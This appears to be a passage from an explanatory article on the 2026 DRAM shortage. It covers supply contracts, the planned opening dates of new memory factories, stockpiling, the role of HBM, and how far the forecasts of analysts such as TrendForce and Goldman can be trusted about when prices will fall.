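Small buyers had warning of this. In September, Gerry Chen, general manager of the memory module maker Team Group, described notices that module makers had recently received from their suppliers (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*). Larger consumer brands were trying to avoid the same problem. In November, EconoTimes relayed a Korean newspaper's report that Apple and Samsung were close to a multiyear DRAM agreement starting in 2027. If signed, the agreement would make Apple's supply safer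 but leave Samsung with less to offer brands without such a deal.

The shortage is more severe for some small buyers than for others. すまほん!! reported that sales of consumer DRAM on the spot market were weak in November and that buyers preferred to use up their stocks. Companies that use older DRAM can also turn to Nanya and Winbond, but a phone brand that needs a large amount of LPDDR5X cannot.

Some 2027 supply was still unsold. Tom's Hardware had reported in August that the three large makers had sold out through 2027, but Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in November that Micron had sold 75% of its output for that year. Micron had signed 26 long-term agreements, with $32 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments, according to 张.

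### When will the new factories open?

The large makers' main projects are due to start in 2027 or 2028. The table gives the planned dates and when each company announced them. The Onyang date comes from 张.

| Maker and site | Planned start | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, first factory at Yongin, South Korea | February 2027 | January 2026 |
| Micron, first new factory in Idaho | Mid-2027 | December 2025 |
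| Samsung, P5 at Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 2028 | November 2025 |
| Samsung, HBM plant at Onyang, South Korea | June 2028 | 2026 |
| Micron, second new factory in Idaho | End of 2028 | December 2025 |

The older dates may have changed, since memory makers have been speeding up construction. Samsung started building the Onyang plant about a year ahead of schedule. SK Hynix moved the completion date of its four Yongin factories from 2045 to 2033. It plans to invest 35.2 trillion won in the second of those factories and 19.1 trillion won in M17, a new plant in Cheongju.

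A factory's opening date usually refers to its first wafers or a finished cleanroom. After that, the maker installs machines in stages, and engineers adjust them until enough of the chips on each wafer work. Each wafer takes about three months to process, and packaging, testing and customers' checks add more time.

Suppose a factory designed for 100,000 wafers a month starts with 10,000 a month in the third quarter of 2027 and adds another 10,000 each quarter. If each wafer takes three months to make, the factory delivers an average of 35,000 a month in 2028, about a third of its capacity, and reaches full output at the beginning of 2030.

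Forecasters give different dates for new supply partly because they are predicting different things. TrendForce expects new factories to start contributing in the second half of 2027, while Samsung expected no significant increase through 2028. These forecasts could both be right, since a few thousand extra wafers would count as a contribution but not as a significant increase.

New plants also vary in how much they help laptop and phone makers. Onyang is mainly a packaging site, so Samsung will probably use the plant to stack and connect HBM chips from its other factories. That could even reduce the supply of conventional DRAM, because more HBM packaging capacity lets Samsung use more wafers for HBM.

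The makers began this expansion late. In November 2025, TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025) projected that DRAM investment would grow by only about 14% in 2026. Spending has since accelerated. Micron invested more than $25 billion in its 2026 fiscal year and plans much more for 2027, including over $10 billion in extra construction spending. The accounting firm Deloitte expected the three makers' combined capital spending to nearly quadruple between 2024 and 2027, according to TechRadar's *Samsung's latest report suggests the RAM crisis is only just getting started*. Most of the factories this money pays for will not add to supply until 2028 or later, when forecasters already expect the market to loosen.

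### What could end the shortage early?

Lower spending on AI would ease the shortage fastest. HBM and server modules use about half of all DRAM bits, so if server customers bought 10% less than planned, total demand would fall by about 5%. That is roughly the shortfall Goldman expects for 2027. But demand would fall that much only if other buyers didn't take the memory instead, and in late 2026 North American cloud providers took nearly everything their Chinese competitors gave up.

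Investors were already preparing for a slowdown. 김 reported that Samsung's shares closed on 23 November at their lowest since March. Goldman calculated that the share prices of Samsung and SK Hynix were consistent with no growth in cloud providers' capital spending in 2028 and memory prices 40% below Goldman's previous forecast.

AI companies could also use less memory for the same work. TrendForce suggested that, besides putting less memory in each system, cloud providers might explore chips with a model's architecture built into the hardware. Smaller memory modules could help within months, but a new chip takes years to design. More efficient models might reduce demand less than engineers hope, because cheaper AI would attract more use.

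Demand could fall more abruptly as buyers use up their stockpiles. Suppose a PC maker that normally keeps eight weeks of memory in stock has built up sixteen because it fears being cut off. If it stops worrying and uses up the extra eight weeks within a 13-week quarter, it needs to buy only five weeks' worth, so its orders fall by more than 60% even though it sells as many PCs as before. If it spreads the reduction over a year, its orders fall by about 15%.

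PC makers were building up stocks in 2026, and TrendForce noted in March that buyers of server memory were also stockpiling aggressively. Any customers who had placed the same order with several suppliers would cancel the extra orders as soon as one supplier could deliver, which would make demand appear to collapse.

Long-term agreements would slow such a fall at first. Micron's contracts require customers to take the memory or pay for it anyway. Goldman estimated that conventional DRAM prices would have to fall 32–54% below its main forecast over the next two years before customers had a strong financial reason to break their contracts. But if contract sales held steady, the rest of the market would absorb the whole drop in demand, so prices for buyers without contracts could fall especially fast.

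### What could prolong it?

If AI demand keeps growing faster than memory makers can expand production, the shortage could last beyond 2028. Zafar reported in July that UBS expected memory demand to outpace supply by 17 percentage points through 2027. Mehrotra said customers wanted more memory over the next five years than Micron could promise them.

HBM could also draw wafers away from laptops again. *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (TechInsights, 2026) found that HBM sold for nearly the same price per bit as conventional DRAM, although it cost about three times as much to make. TechInsights expected that to change. TrendForce forecast that HBM4 would sell for $3–5.50 per gigabit in 2027, EconoTimes reported. If a wafer of HBM4 holds a third as many bits as a wafer of conventional DRAM, HBM4 must sell for $5.70 per gigabit to earn as much per wafer as memory priced at $1.90, Counterpoint's average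 for the third quarter. The top of TrendForce's range is close to that.

The makers could also build more slowly than they have announced. Samsung and SK Hynix told banks in late 2025 that they were wary of expanding quickly and put profitability first, according to a Korean report in TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025). Samsung already plans to install machines only as demand requires, and the others could do the same. Chinese suppliers make this riskier, because CXMT might take the sales they give up. Goldman assumed CXMT's output would grow by 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028.

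Consumer demand could also slow the decline in prices. Many people delayed buying laptops and phones in 2026, and manufacturers put less memory in the devices they sold. If prices fell, some of those people would buy, and manufacturers would go back to fitting 16 GB instead of 8 GB.

### How far can the forecasts be trusted?

Memory makers have the most to gain from predictions of a long shortage, because these predictions encourage customers to sign long-term agreements. If DRAM revenue reaches $1.15 trillion in 2027, a 1% difference in price would be worth about $11.5 billion that year. TechInsights reported that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were expected to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. Module makers such as Team Group also benefit if shops buy their stock before prices rise.

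Banks may want business from the companies they analyse, but they also earn money when clients trade shares, and a striking change of view encourages trading. Goldman cut its target for Samsung's share price from 500,000 won to 350,000 but still advised clients to buy. TrendForce and Counterpoint sell research to both memory makers and their customers, so they have little reason to favour one side consistently, though frequent changes in the outlook help them sell subscriptions.

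TrendForce's past forecasts are a better reason for caution. In July 2025, it thought contract prices were increasingly likely to fall in the first half of 2026. On 3 September, it expected them to peak in late 2025 and decline from early 2026 as new capacity arrived. A week later, it still expected a decline, but a smaller one. By 29 October, it expected DDR5 prices to rise throughout 2026.

TrendForce repeatedly underestimated how much memory AI servers would need. In May, it raised its forecast of 2026 memory revenue from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion in a single revision, and the November figures imply about $1 trillion. The forecast of a fall in 2028 is for more than a year ahead, and the September 2025 forecast proved wrong within two months.

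The small declines in spot prices in November 2026 are weak evidence that the market has turned, because spot prices fell much more steeply that spring and contract prices still kept rising.

The November forecasts rest on more evidence than those of 2025. Some customers had reduced their orders, the new factories were under construction, and several firms reached similar conclusions within three weeks. But these firms were looking at the same factories and many of the same customers, so they could all be wrong if they misjudge AI spending again.

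Contract prices seem more likely than not to fall during 2028, but the fall could easily start two or three quarters earlier or later than TrendForce expects. Shop prices lag behind contract prices, so a fall that began in January 2028 might not reach shoppers until the summer.
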